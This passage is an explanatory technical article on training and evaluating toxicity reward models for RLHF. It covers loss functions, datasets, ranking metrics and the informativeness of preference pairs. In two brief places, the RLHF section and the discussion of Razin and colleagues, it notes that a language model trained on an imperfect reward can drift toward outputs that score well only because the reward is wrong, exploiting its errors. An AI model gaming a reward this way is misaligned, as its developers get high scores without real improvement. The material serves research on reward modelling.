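# Dataset size and informativeness in training toxicity reward models

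## What is a toxicity reward model, and what data is it trained on?

A reward model is a function, in practice a neural network, that takes a text and returns a single number. Developers use that number to train a language model, making outputs with high scores more likely and outputs with low scores less likely. A toxicity reward model scores only toxicity, and should score non-toxic text above toxic text. Definitions of toxicity vary, but a common one comes from Perspective API, a commercial service that scores online comments. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) gives it as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

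Developers need a toxicity score because language models learn to write from web text, which includes insults. Gehman and colleagues gave harmless prompts to five models of the time, including GPT-3, and sampled 25 continuations for each prompt. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic was between 44% and 60%, depending on the model. Blocking a list of swearwords lowered this chance only slightly for GPT-2, from 48% to 43%.

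### What the score does in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that puts the reward model to work. In the version that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model R to the comparisons. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then samples outputs from the language model, scores them with R, and adjusts the language model so that the average score rises. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, the reference model. Without the penalty, training can drift towards a narrow set of odd outputs that score well only because R is wrong about them. For a prompt x and an output o, training maximises the average of

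R(o) − β · log[π(o|x) / π_ref(o|x)],

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the output, and β sets the price of moving away. Zhao proves that the best possible π is proportional to

π_ref(o|x) · exp(R(o)/β).

For a non-toxic answer, o+, and a toxic answer, o-, to the same prompt, the formula implies that training multiplies the odds of o+ against o- by exp(Δ/β), where Δ = R(o+) − R(o-) is the reward gap. With β = 1 and a gap of 2, the odds go up by a factor of 7.4. Real training only approximates this, since nobody can enumerate every possible answer, but the formula shows that a wider gap moves the language model further. Adding 100 to every score has no effect because the gap stays the same.

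### How it differs from a classifier

A toxicity classifier outputs the probability that a text is toxic, and a threshold, often 0.5, determines whether the text is labeled toxic. Such a classifier can be turned into a reward model with very little change. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) negates the output of a classifier f, R*(o) = −f(o), so that less toxic text gets a higher reward. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) also uses a public toxicity classifier as the reward for its RLHF runs. The same network can therefore serve as both classifier and reward model, but it can perform well in one role and poorly in the other.

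A verdict depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. Scores of 0.7 and 0.9 both mean "toxic", and a moderator deletes both comments. The reinforcement-learning algorithm also uses the difference between those scores, and the differences among scores on the harmless side. A reward model trained on comparisons has no natural threshold, because comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. Patel and colleagues therefore had to choose a cut-off on their training data before they could report accuracy.

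Moderation classifiers also score mostly human-written text, while a reward model scores the output of a language model that is being trained to get higher scores. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's labels with their own on 100 web documents and 100 texts from GPT-2. Agreement was 88% on the web documents and 80% on the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation between their judgments and Perspective's toxicity scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The size of the drop is uncertain with only 100 texts of each kind, but lower agreement on machine-written text is a concern because a reward model scores only such text during RLHF.

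### Three kinds of training data

The simplest training example is a single text labelled toxic or non-toxic. "Thanks for fixing that date" is labelled non-toxic, and "Only a fool would write this paragraph" is labelled toxic. Developers train a classifier on these examples and negate its score to get a reward, as above. Each text is labelled on its own, and these two differ in topic as well as tone, so the model has to learn from other examples that topic is irrelevant.

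A preference pair consists of two texts, one preferred and one rejected, usually answers to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour played music until two again." The preferred answer, o+, is "That sounds tiring. Could you ask him to stop at eleven?" The rejected one, o-, is "He's an idiot, and so are you for putting up with it." Zhao points out that this format became popular because a rater can often say which of two answers is better without being able to write the ideal answer or score either one. However, a pair only shows which answer is better, so both might be acceptable or both bad.

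The last kind is the demonstration, a single output offered as an example of good behaviour, with no rejected alternative. The polite reply to the complaint about the neighbour would be a demonstration if it came alone. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage that usually comes before RLHF, uses demonstrations directly as text to imitate. They are harder to use for training a reward model, because a function that gives every text the same score is consistent with any number of demonstrations. The developer therefore has to supply something to contrast them with.

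### From a pair to a loss

The usual way to learn from preference pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons. It uses σ(Δ) as the probability that a rater prefers o+, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(Δ), averaged over the pairs. The main alternative is the hinge loss, max(0, M − Δ), where M is a margin the developer chooses. With M = 1, the two losses for three values of the gap are as follows.

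| Reward gap Δ | σ(Δ) | Bradley–Terry loss | Hinge loss, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 3 |

At Δ = 0 the model gives the two texts equal scores, and the Bradley–Terry loss is log 2. For a pair in the wrong order, the loss grows almost in proportion to the size of the mistake. The two losses differ on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The Bradley–Terry loss shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so every pair keeps some influence on training. The hinge loss is exactly zero when the gap exceeds M, so pairs with a gap that large have no influence.

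The margin is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the gap in every correctly ranked pair ten times as wide, so developers have to limit the scale of R in some way or the hinge loss becomes trivial to satisfy. Patel and colleagues set M to 0.8. They also use a softmax loss with a temperature τ, which simplifies to −log σ(Δ/τ). At their setting of τ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry loss.

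Joselowitz and colleagues give an example of this arithmetic. They took a Wikipedia comment that tells another editor to stop changing a page and ends in a short insult, and scored it with and without the insult. Removing the insult raised their original reward model's score from 1.28 to 4.13, a gap of 2.85, which gives a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.056. The score from the smaller of two reconstructed reward models rose only from 1.37 to 1.39, and that gap of 0.02 gives a loss of 0.683, barely better than chance. The larger reconstructed model ranked the two versions correctly with the widest gap of the three, from −8.74 to −2.27, but a cut-off at zero would label both versions toxic because both scores are negative.

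### Pairs from two models

Joselowitz and colleagues reconstructed their reward models by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function is used to find behaviour that scores well on it, whereas in IRL the researcher assumes that observed behaviour pursues some reward and infers the reward function from it. For language models, this requires a base model and a version of it trained with RLHF to reduce toxicity. The researcher gives both models the same prompt, labels the aligned model's output o+ and the base model's output o-, and fits R to score o+ higher, using a hinge loss or a similar loss. The aligned model's outputs serve as demonstrations, and the base model's outputs supply the rejected alternatives. Patel and colleagues made 20,000 such pairs for each model family, from prompts with a Perspective score above 0.5.

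The preference label comes from which model wrote which output, not from a person comparing them. It is reliable only if the base model's output is toxic, and often it isn't. In a toy experiment, Joselowitz and colleagues had a small model complete sentences of the form "The [someone] is [adjective]". Before RLHF, 151 of its 500 completions used an adjective from the toxic list, 217 used one from the non-toxic list, and the rest were mostly invented words. They kept only toxic completions as o-. Without this filter, most of their pairs would have shown no contrast in toxicity.

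### Four datasets

Most of the evidence on toxicity reward models rests on a handful of public datasets, and a row means something different in each.

The Jigsaw toxic comments come from Wikipedia discussion pages. Each row holds one comment and six labels, each 0 or 1, for toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate, according to the dataset card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. The dataset has 159,571 comments for training and 63,978 for testing, and a 1 means that most of the human annotators chose that label, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. For *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a related release of over 100,000 comments, several workers on the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower judged each comment. Researchers seldom use the whole Jigsaw file. Joselowitz and colleagues, for example, took 1,000 toxic and 1,000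 non-toxic sentences and trained on 1,500 of them.

RealToxicityPrompts contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of toxicity and split every sentence in half, so each row holds a prompt, its continuation and separate toxicity scores for the two. There are 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. All the scores come from Perspective API, not from human raters. Each row has only one continuation, so it is not a preference pair. To get pairs, a researcher has to feed the prompts to a language model and compare its continuations.

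HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, consists of preference pairs. Each row holds two versions of a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, one with the reply a crowdworker chose and one with the reply they rejected. HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless", and the helpful part mostly doesn't concern toxicity. Each row of PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, has a prompt and two answers, with separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer. Both datasets also cover harms other than toxicity, such as advice on committing crimes, so results on them apply only in part to toxicity. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, list HH-RLHF with 321,600 samples labeled by humans and PKU-SafeRLHF with 118,251 samples labeled by people and a language model together. Their estimates of how many labels are wrong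 differ widely between the two datasets. They define a sample as a prompt with one answer, so each comparison in HH-RLHF probably counts as two samples.

### What "dataset size" counts

That double counting is a mild case of a common problem, which is that "dataset size" can mean the number of rows, distinct texts, distinct prompts or human judgements, and these four counts can differ widely. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia, had at least ten crowdworkers judge every comment, so it collected at least ten times as many judgements as there were comments to judge.

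| Data | Rows | Distinct texts | Distinct prompts | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic completions after RLHF in the toy experiment of Joselowitz and colleagues | 499 | 31 different adjectives | at most 250 | none; a word list decided |
| Pairs for one model family in Patel and colleagues | 20,000 | at most 40,000 | at most 20,000 | none on the pairs |
| Personal-attack comments in Wulczyn and colleagues | 115,737 | about as many | no prompts | over a million |

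In the toy experiment, which is the extreme case, RLHF had removed the toxic adjectives and with them most of the variety. The 499 completions after RLHF shared 31 adjectives, while the 217 non-toxic completions before it had used 50. Doubling such a set by sampling again adds hardly any new words. Pairing sentences can also add rows without adding any text. For example, 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences form 562,500 pairs, but every pair repeats judgements already contained in the 1,500 labels.

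Most of the money goes on human judgements. With 10,000 judgements, a developer can label 10,000 comments once each, label 1,000 comments ten times each, or compare 10,000 pairs of answers. Repeated judgements of the same comment carry extra information. Wulczyn and colleagues trained the same classifier once on the majority verdict and once on the share of workers who saw an attack. Using the share raised AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless comment, from 95.9% to 96.6%. Both versions used all ten judgements per comment, so the result does not show whether ten judgements of one comment are worth more than one judgement of each of ten comments.

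Joselowitz and colleagues firmly advise practitioners to collect diverse examples with a strong signal "rather than maximising dataset size", based largely on the toy experiment with adjectives. Larger collections such as HH-RLHF reflect the opposite assumption, that enough ordinary comparisons will cover what matters. If the number of human judgements is fixed, a developer has to choose which examples to have people judge.

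## What do ranking metrics show when the mix of training data changes?

The advice of Joselowitz and colleagues to put a strong signal ahead of dataset size relies heavily on two metrics. When they kept the toxic examples in their toy experiment fixed and added more non-toxic ones, the reward model's precision and Kendall's τ, a measure of how well its scores rank the texts, both fell. Either metric can fall even when the model distinguishes toxic from harmless text just as well as before, because both also depend on the test data, and precision also depends on a threshold.

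### The metrics on six texts

Suppose a reward model scores a non-toxic and a toxic answer to each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Score of the non-toxic answer | Score of the toxic answer | Reward gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −1.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −2.0 | 1.7 |

Precision, recall and F1 need a threshold. With the threshold at 0, the model labels three texts toxic, and two of them are. Precision is the share of texts labelled toxic that are toxic, here 2/3. Recall is the share of toxic texts that are labelled toxic, also 2/3. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.67. If the developer moves the threshold to 1, the model also labels the toxic answer to prompt 1 as toxic. Precision rises to 0.75, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.86, although no score has changed. Toxic text is the positive class here, meaning the class the label identifies,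 but a study can also treat non-toxic text as positive.

The other metrics use the scores directly. Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the non-toxic answer scores higher, and this model gets all three right. AUC compares every non-toxic text with every toxic text, whatever the prompt. The model gets eight of these nine comparisons right (0.89), because the non-toxic answer to prompt 3 scores below the toxic answer to prompt 1. This mistake would do little harm in training because RLHF only compares answers to the same prompt, so pairwise accuracy is closer to what training needs.

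Kendall's τ (unrelated to the temperature τ in the softmax loss) compares every text with every other text, which makes 15 pairs. A pair is concordant if the scores and the truth put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and N pairs in all, the two common versions are

τ-a = (C − D) / N

τ-b = (C − D) / √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)],

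where T₁ counts the pairs that are tied in the truth and T₂ the pairs that are tied in the scores. If the truth is just a label, two toxic texts are tied, and so are two non-toxic ones. Six of the 15 pairs are ties of this kind. The other nine are the comparisons that AUC uses, so C is 8, D is 1, τ-a is 7/15 = 0.47 and τ-b is 7/√(9 × 15) = 0.60.

### STARC

AUC and τ ignore the size of the gaps between scores. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions, called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, that take it into account. Skalse and colleagues remove the differences between two reward functions that cannot affect which behaviour is better, rescale both functions to a standard size and measure how far apart they are. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies (possible ways of behaving) in the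 same order. They also prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret, which is the true reward that a developer can lose by optimising the learned function. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions for small random environments, one STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for an older measure called EPIC.

For texts with one score each, only shift and scale are left to remove. The version that Patel and colleagues use subtracts the mean from a list of scores r and divides by the sum of the absolute values:

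s = (r − mean(r)) / Σ|r − mean(r)|

STARC = Σ|s_learned − s_true|.

The STARC distance lies between 0 and 2, and lower is better. Suppose three texts have true scores of 1, 0 and −1. Learned scores of 12, 10 and 8 give a distance of 0. Learned scores of 1, 0.9 and −1.9 also put the texts in the right order, but the distance is 0.47 because the model gives the best and middle texts nearly the same score. AUC can therefore improve while STARC gets worse, as Patel and colleagues found with one training method.

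A distance computed over 2,000 Jigsaw comments describes the reward function only on those comments, unlike the guarantees of Skalse and colleagues, which cover the whole function. Skalse and colleagues raise the same objection to test sets in general, because optimising a reward function changes the distribution of behaviour, and the function may no longer be accurate on the new distribution.

| Metric | Value for the six texts | Needs a threshold | Depends on the share of toxic text in the test set |
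|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | yes | yes |
| Recall | 0.67 | yes | no |
| F1 | 0.67 | yes | yes |
| Pairwise accuracy | 1.00 | no | no |
| AUC | 0.89 | no | no |
| τ-a | 0.47 | no | yes |
| τ-b | 0.60 | no | yes |
| STARC, true scores of 1 and −1 | 0.67 | no | yes |

### Why a perfect model scores well below 1 on τ

When the labels are used as the ground truth, two toxic texts have no correct order, so no model can rank them correctly. These pairs still count in the denominator of τ, which limits how high τ can be.

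Take a large test set of n texts with a share p of toxic ones. It has about n²/2 pairs, of which p(1 − p)n² consist of one toxic and one non-toxic text. If no two scores are equal, the model orders a fraction AUC of these mixed pairs correctly and the rest wrongly, so

C − D = (2·AUC − 1) · p(1 − p)n².

Dividing by n²/2 gives τ-a. For τ-b, the two factors under the root are the number of mixed pairs and the number of all pairs, and their product has the square root n²·√[p(1 − p)/2]. Hence

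τ-a = (2·AUC − 1) · 2p(1 − p)

τ-b = (2·AUC − 1) · √[2p(1 − p)].

On balanced data, a perfect model has a τ-a of 0.50 and a τ-b of 0.71. When 10% of the texts are toxic, these maximums are 0.18 and 0.42. The maximums are slightly higher for small samples, so a perfect model would get a τ-a of 0.60 and a τ-b of 0.77 on the six texts.

Joselowitz and colleagues report τ = 0.40 for the reward model in their toy experiment. On balanced data, a τ this far below its maximum of 1 still means an AUC of about 0.78 if they computed τ-b, or 0.90 if they computed τ-a. They do not state which they used. The true scores may also have taken more than two values, because their original reward function gave a non-toxic adjective 0.5 and a toxic one −0.5, plus random noise of up to 0.2 in either direction. If they computed τ against those noisy rewards, the true scores had no ties, so τ-b equals τ-a. The order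 within each class was also random, so 0.40 means an AUC of about 0.90 with either version.

Ties in the scores have the opposite effect on τ-b. If a study computes τ-b from the model's verdicts (toxic or non-toxic) instead of its scores, a perfect model reaches 1. Two published values of τ are comparable only if both studies used the same version of τ, the same kind of ground truth and the same class proportions.

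### How precision depends on the class share

Precision depends on the class share even more strongly. Let p now be the share of the positive class, TPR the true-positive rate (another name for recall) and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of negative texts that wrongly get the positive label. Then

precision = p·TPR / [p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR].

The toy reward model had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.745033, which matches 225/302. These figures fit a test set of 250 positive and 250 negative texts, with 225 true positives and 77 false positives. The false-positive rate would then be about 0.3. The table shows the metrics for a model with these rates and an AUC of 0.90 when only the mix of positive and negative test texts changes.

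| Share of the positive class | Precision | F1 | τ-a | τ-b | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

A reader who saw only the precision column would conclude that the model had fallen apart.

### What could explain the reported fall

Joselowitz and colleagues do not state whether the test data changed along with the training data when they added non-toxic examples. If it did, the change in the test mix alone could explain some of the fall in precision, provided that toxic text was the positive class. If non-toxic text was the positive class, adding it to the test set would have raised precision, from 0.75 when non-toxic text made up 50% of the set to 0.90 at 75%. The paper contains conflicting evidence about which class was positive. In the main text, they interpret the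 high recall as evidence that the model is good at recognising non-toxic outputs, but in a figure caption they credit it with high accuracy on toxic ones.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so adding non-toxic text to a mostly toxic test set raises the maximum possible τ until the classes are equal, and lowers it after that. If the researchers stopped at 250 texts of each class, a changing test mix would have raised τ, and the real loss of ranking quality would be larger than the reported one.

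Another of their results suggests that the test set stayed the same. In the companion experiment, they kept the non-toxic examples fixed and added toxic ones. Precision was 0.64 when the training data had no toxic examples. If the test set had had the same mix, it would have contained only non-toxic text, and precision would have been 1 or 0, depending on which class was positive. So the test set must have contained both classes, at least at that point.

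Even with a fixed test set, precision may have fallen because the scores shifted relative to the threshold. Suppose that non-toxic is the positive class and that extra non-toxic training text makes the model more likely to label a text non-toxic, raising the true-positive rate from 0.90 to 0.95 and the false-positive rate from 0.30 to 0.45. On balanced data, precision drops from 0.75 to 0.68 and recall stays high. Joselowitz and colleagues describe this pattern, and a developer could reverse it by moving the threshold.

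Their larger experiment shows that accuracy at a single threshold can understate how well a model ranks texts. The reward model they reconstructed from a 70-million-parameter language model gave non-toxic test texts an average score of 11.06 (standard deviation 5.78) and toxic ones 1.07 (standard deviation 4.89). In one analysis it passed 99.2% of the non-toxic texts but caught only 50% of the toxic ones, an accuracy of about 75%. If the scores in each class are roughly normally distributed, these averages and standard deviations imply an AUC of about 0.91, and a threshold of 6 would give an accuracy of about 83%. The main text reports 84% for this model, so the 75% and 84% may differ only because of the threshold.

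τ doesn't depend on a threshold, so a threshold shift cannot explain its fall. If the test set was fixed, the order of the scores must have changed, and the fall in τ is better evidence than the fall in precision that the extra text did some harm. The change may also have been noise. With 250 texts of each class, the 95% margin on an AUC of 0.78 is about ±0.04 by a standard approximation, or ±0.06 in τ-b. The true margin is probably wider, because the approximation assumes the texts are independent, and texts that share a few dozen adjectives are not.

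### Does better ranking give a better language model?

Even a real gain in AUC matters only if it improves the language model trained on the reward model's scores. Several studies have compared reward models on both ranking accuracy and the results of training with them, though for general helpfulness and skill, not toxicity. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) looked at the top models on RewardBench, a widely used test of pairwise accuracy, and found that a model's score correlated negatively with the results of using it for RLHF.

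In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. They compared scores on this test with how well reward models performed in two uses. The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model selects one. Across 113 reward models, with N = 16, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

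The correlation was much weaker for RLHF, which Malik and colleagues ran with 17 reward models. Before RLHF, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced language models of about the same quality, near 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in RLHF. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient.

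*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this. It studies reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the outputs a particular language model is likely to produce. If the variance is low, all the likely outputs score about the same, and the reinforcement-learning algorithm has almost no gradient to follow. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

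Accuracy depends only on order, so a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still have a variance close to zero. A second theorem shows that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong but scores a single good output far above the rest. The proof covers a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. A third theorem, for the same simplified setting, shows that the best reward model for one language model can be nearly useless for another, because the two produce different outputs.

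Razin and colleagues tested this on real language models. They took one with 2.8 billion parameters and trained five reward models on different mixes of preference pairs. For some prompts the pairs came from the language model, and for the rest they came from the UltraFeedback dataset. A strong public reward model labelled all the pairs in place of human judges. The researchers made a sixth reward model by compressing the public model's scores without changing their order. All the variances in the table are on a common scale.

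| Prompts with pairs from the language model itself | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| squeezed stand-in | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last of the five training sets, which has no pairs from the language model, gives the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback, so anyone selecting by that metric would choose it. But it gives the lowest accuracy on the outputs that RLHF will score, and the lowest variance.

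After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy correlated best, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow, and they note that higher accuracy does not always go with worse results. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but no matching rise in true reward, because it was inaccurate. Accuracy also matters more in longer training. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward levels off earlier and may start to fall as the language model exploits the errors. For best-of-N sampling, where only the order matters, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, which fits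 the high correlation that Malik and colleagues found.

The Wikipedia comment with the short insult is a small example of the same problem. The smaller reconstructed model ranked the comment's two versions correctly, but with β = 1, the 0.02 gap between their rewards raises the odds of the clean version by only 2%.

### What a data-selection study should report

Researchers comparing training sets should test every reward model on the same fixed set of texts and report how many are toxic and non-toxic. The safest main metric is AUC, or pairwise accuracy if the texts are answers to the same prompts, because neither depends on the share of toxic texts. If researchers report τ, they should name the version and say whether the ground truth is labels or scores. If they report precision, they should say which class is positive and how they chose the threshold. They should also include the confusion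 matrix so that readers can calculate precision for a different share of toxic texts.

The test texts should include outputs of the language model that the reward model will train, since Razin and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both found that results on other texts can mislead. On those outputs, the size of the score gaps matters as much as their sign. One easy measure is the average gap within a prompt divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. One part of RewardBench 2 similarly checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. For toxicity, that would mean checking whether the gap between a polite answer and an insult is wider than the gap between two polite answers.

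The last measurement is the toxicity of the language model after RLHF, taken at several points in training with a scorer other than the reward model. Measuring this well takes several runs. Joselowitz and colleagues trained their smaller language model with the original reward and with the reconstructed one, using 15 random seeds. The probability of toxic output was 6.71% ± 0.37 with the original and 6.15% ± 1.02 with the reconstruction, so a single run of each could easily have reversed their order.

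## What makes one training example more informative than another?

A reward model learns from a pair only through the difference between its two texts. How much it learns depends on what that difference contains and on how strongly the model's scores already favor the correct order. Both are easy to calculate for a linear reward model, which gives a text the score R(o) = w·h(o). The vector h(o) is a fixed list of numbers, or features, describing the text, and w holds the weight that training finds for each feature. Joselowitz and colleagues used this kind of model in their larger experiments. They froze the language model and trained one linear layer on top, so h(o) was the language model's internal representation of the text.

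### What a pair adds

For each pair, let x = h(o+) − h(o-) be the difference vector. The reward gap is then Δ = w·x, and features the two texts share cancel out.

The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is −log σ(w·x), and its gradient with respect to w is

−(1 − σ(Δ))·x.

The size of the gradient is (1 − σ(Δ))·|x|, so training moves w along x, and the step shrinks as the model becomes surer of the right order. Differentiating a second time gives

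σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))·xxᵀ,

where xxᵀ is the square table of products of the entries of x. This is what the pair adds to the information matrix for w. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, take the formula from the theory of logistic regression, since a linear Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on difference vectors. With many pairs, the inverse of the summed matrix approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights. More information in some direction means that fewer values of w in that direction still fit the data.

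The factor σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) is 0.25 at Δ = 0 and about 0.018 at Δ = 4, so about 14 pairs with a gap of 4 add as much information as one pair with a gap of 0 and the same x. This is because raters nearly always agree on a pair with a wide gap, and a very high rate of agreement is a poor measure of the gap's size. If the share who prefer o+ rises from 50% to 51%, the implied gap grows by 0.04, but a rise from 98% to 99% increases it by 0.70. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore recommends comparing texts that are fairly close in reward, and some training methods concentrate on these near-ties.

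The gradient and the information differ when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order. The Bradley–Terry gradient is larger when the model is confidently wrong than when the two scores are similar, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as largest when the scores are similar. At Δ = −4 the gradient factor is 0.98, compared with 0.50 at Δ = 0, while the information factor is 0.018, as it is at Δ = 4. The information formula requires the true w, which nobody knows before training. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that the best set of comparisons therefore depends on the very quantities the comparisons are meant to measure. In practice developers use the current estimate of w, so a pair that the model gets badly wrong looks uninformative even though training on it would correct a large mistake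 (or, if the label is wrong, cause one).

### An example with two features

Suppose a toxicity reward model has two features. The first is 1 if a text has no swearwords and 0 if it has any. The second is 1 if the text shows no contempt and 0 if it does, as in "I wouldn't expect someone like you to follow this." A developer has 1,000 pairs that differ only in swearing, with x = (1, 0), and 10 pairs that differ only in contempt, with x = (0, 1). Both weights start at zero, so Δ = 0 for every pair.

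Each pair adds 0.25 to the information about one weight and nothing to the information about the other. The two weights' totals are 250 and 2.5, and the standard error of each weight is one over the square root of its total.

| Swearing pairs | Contempt pairs | Standard error, swearing | Standard error, contempt | Determinant of the information matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 625 |
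| 2,000 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 2,500 |

Adding another 1,000 swearing pairs doesn't change the error on contempt, while adding 30 contempt pairs halves it. The approximation is rough with only 10 pairs, but the comparison between the rows holds. An example is redundant in this sense if its difference vector points in a direction the data already has plenty of information about.

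The determinant in the last column combines the information about all the weights into one number. Choosing pairs to maximise it is called D-optimal design, and 10 more contempt pairs would increase it as much as 1,000 more swearing pairs. Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using three language models and the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. D-optimal selection, with or without counting the pairs already collected, gave better and more stable results than the alternatives. These included choosing the pairs the model was least sure of and choosing the pairs with the most varied difference vectors. Each of these two methods uses only one of the two factors in the formula. Another reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment does not test how well selection works when human raters make mistakes.

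The training pairs in Joselowitz and colleagues' toy experiment provided very few directions to learn from. The toxic completions used 28 different adjectives, and the non-toxic completions after RLHF used 31. If the rest of the sentence cancels out within each pair, these 59 adjectives give at most 58 independent difference vectors, no matter how many pairs the researchers form.

### Error bounds

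The standard errors above are approximations for large samples. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound that holds for any number of pairs n. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the pairs, d the number of features, w* the true weights and ŵ the estimate that makes the observed preferences most likely. If the pairs cover every direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

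√[(ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w*)] ≤ C·√[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)],

where C is a constant. The number γ equals σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) at t = LB, where L and B are upper limits on the lengths of h(o) and w. This is the same factor as in the information matrix, at a wide gap, so the guarantee weakens when rewards can be far apart.

Because Σ is on the left-hand side, the bound is tight in directions that the data covers well and loose in the others. In the example, the second 1,000 swearing pairs roughly double n, which shrinks the right-hand side by a factor of 1.4. They also reduce the share of contempt pairs, and therefore the weight of contempt in Σ, by the same factor that n grows. The two effects cancel, so the bound on the contempt weight does not change.

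If no pair covers a direction, there is no bound in that direction. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the answer with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. They propose lowering the estimated reward of answers that the data covers poorly, which makes the shortfall shrink in proportion to 1/√n. They regard the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model as a rough version of this adjustment. They suggest collecting new data by comparing the pair with the largest value of √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), which is about 1 for a swearing pair in the example and about 10 for a contempt pair.

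A similar limit applies to non-linear reward models. For a general class of reward functions, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) bounds the sum of squared errors in the reward gap over the training pairs. The bound does not grow with the number of pairs, so if a developer repeats one comparison a thousand times, the error on that comparison must become small. The bound gives no guarantee for pairs unlike those in the training set.

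### What a minimal pair does

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ in only one property, such as "The file you sent won't open" and "The file you sent won't open, you halfwit". The texts share their topic, grammar and most of their length, so the insult is nearly all that is left to explain the preference. If the toxic text were instead a long rant about a football match, the pair would also differ in topic and length, and training would partly attribute the preference to those differences.

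Joselowitz and colleagues edited several comments besides the Wikipedia comment with the short insult, and the resulting changes in score show what their reward models had learned to respond to. The table compares the change for the Wikipedia comment with the changes for three others.

| Edit | Original reward model | Smaller reconstruction | Larger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short insult removed from a one-line comment | +2.85 | +0.02 | +6.47 |
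| Polite comment about deleting a page, reworded politely | +0.07 | −7.67 | −10.53 |
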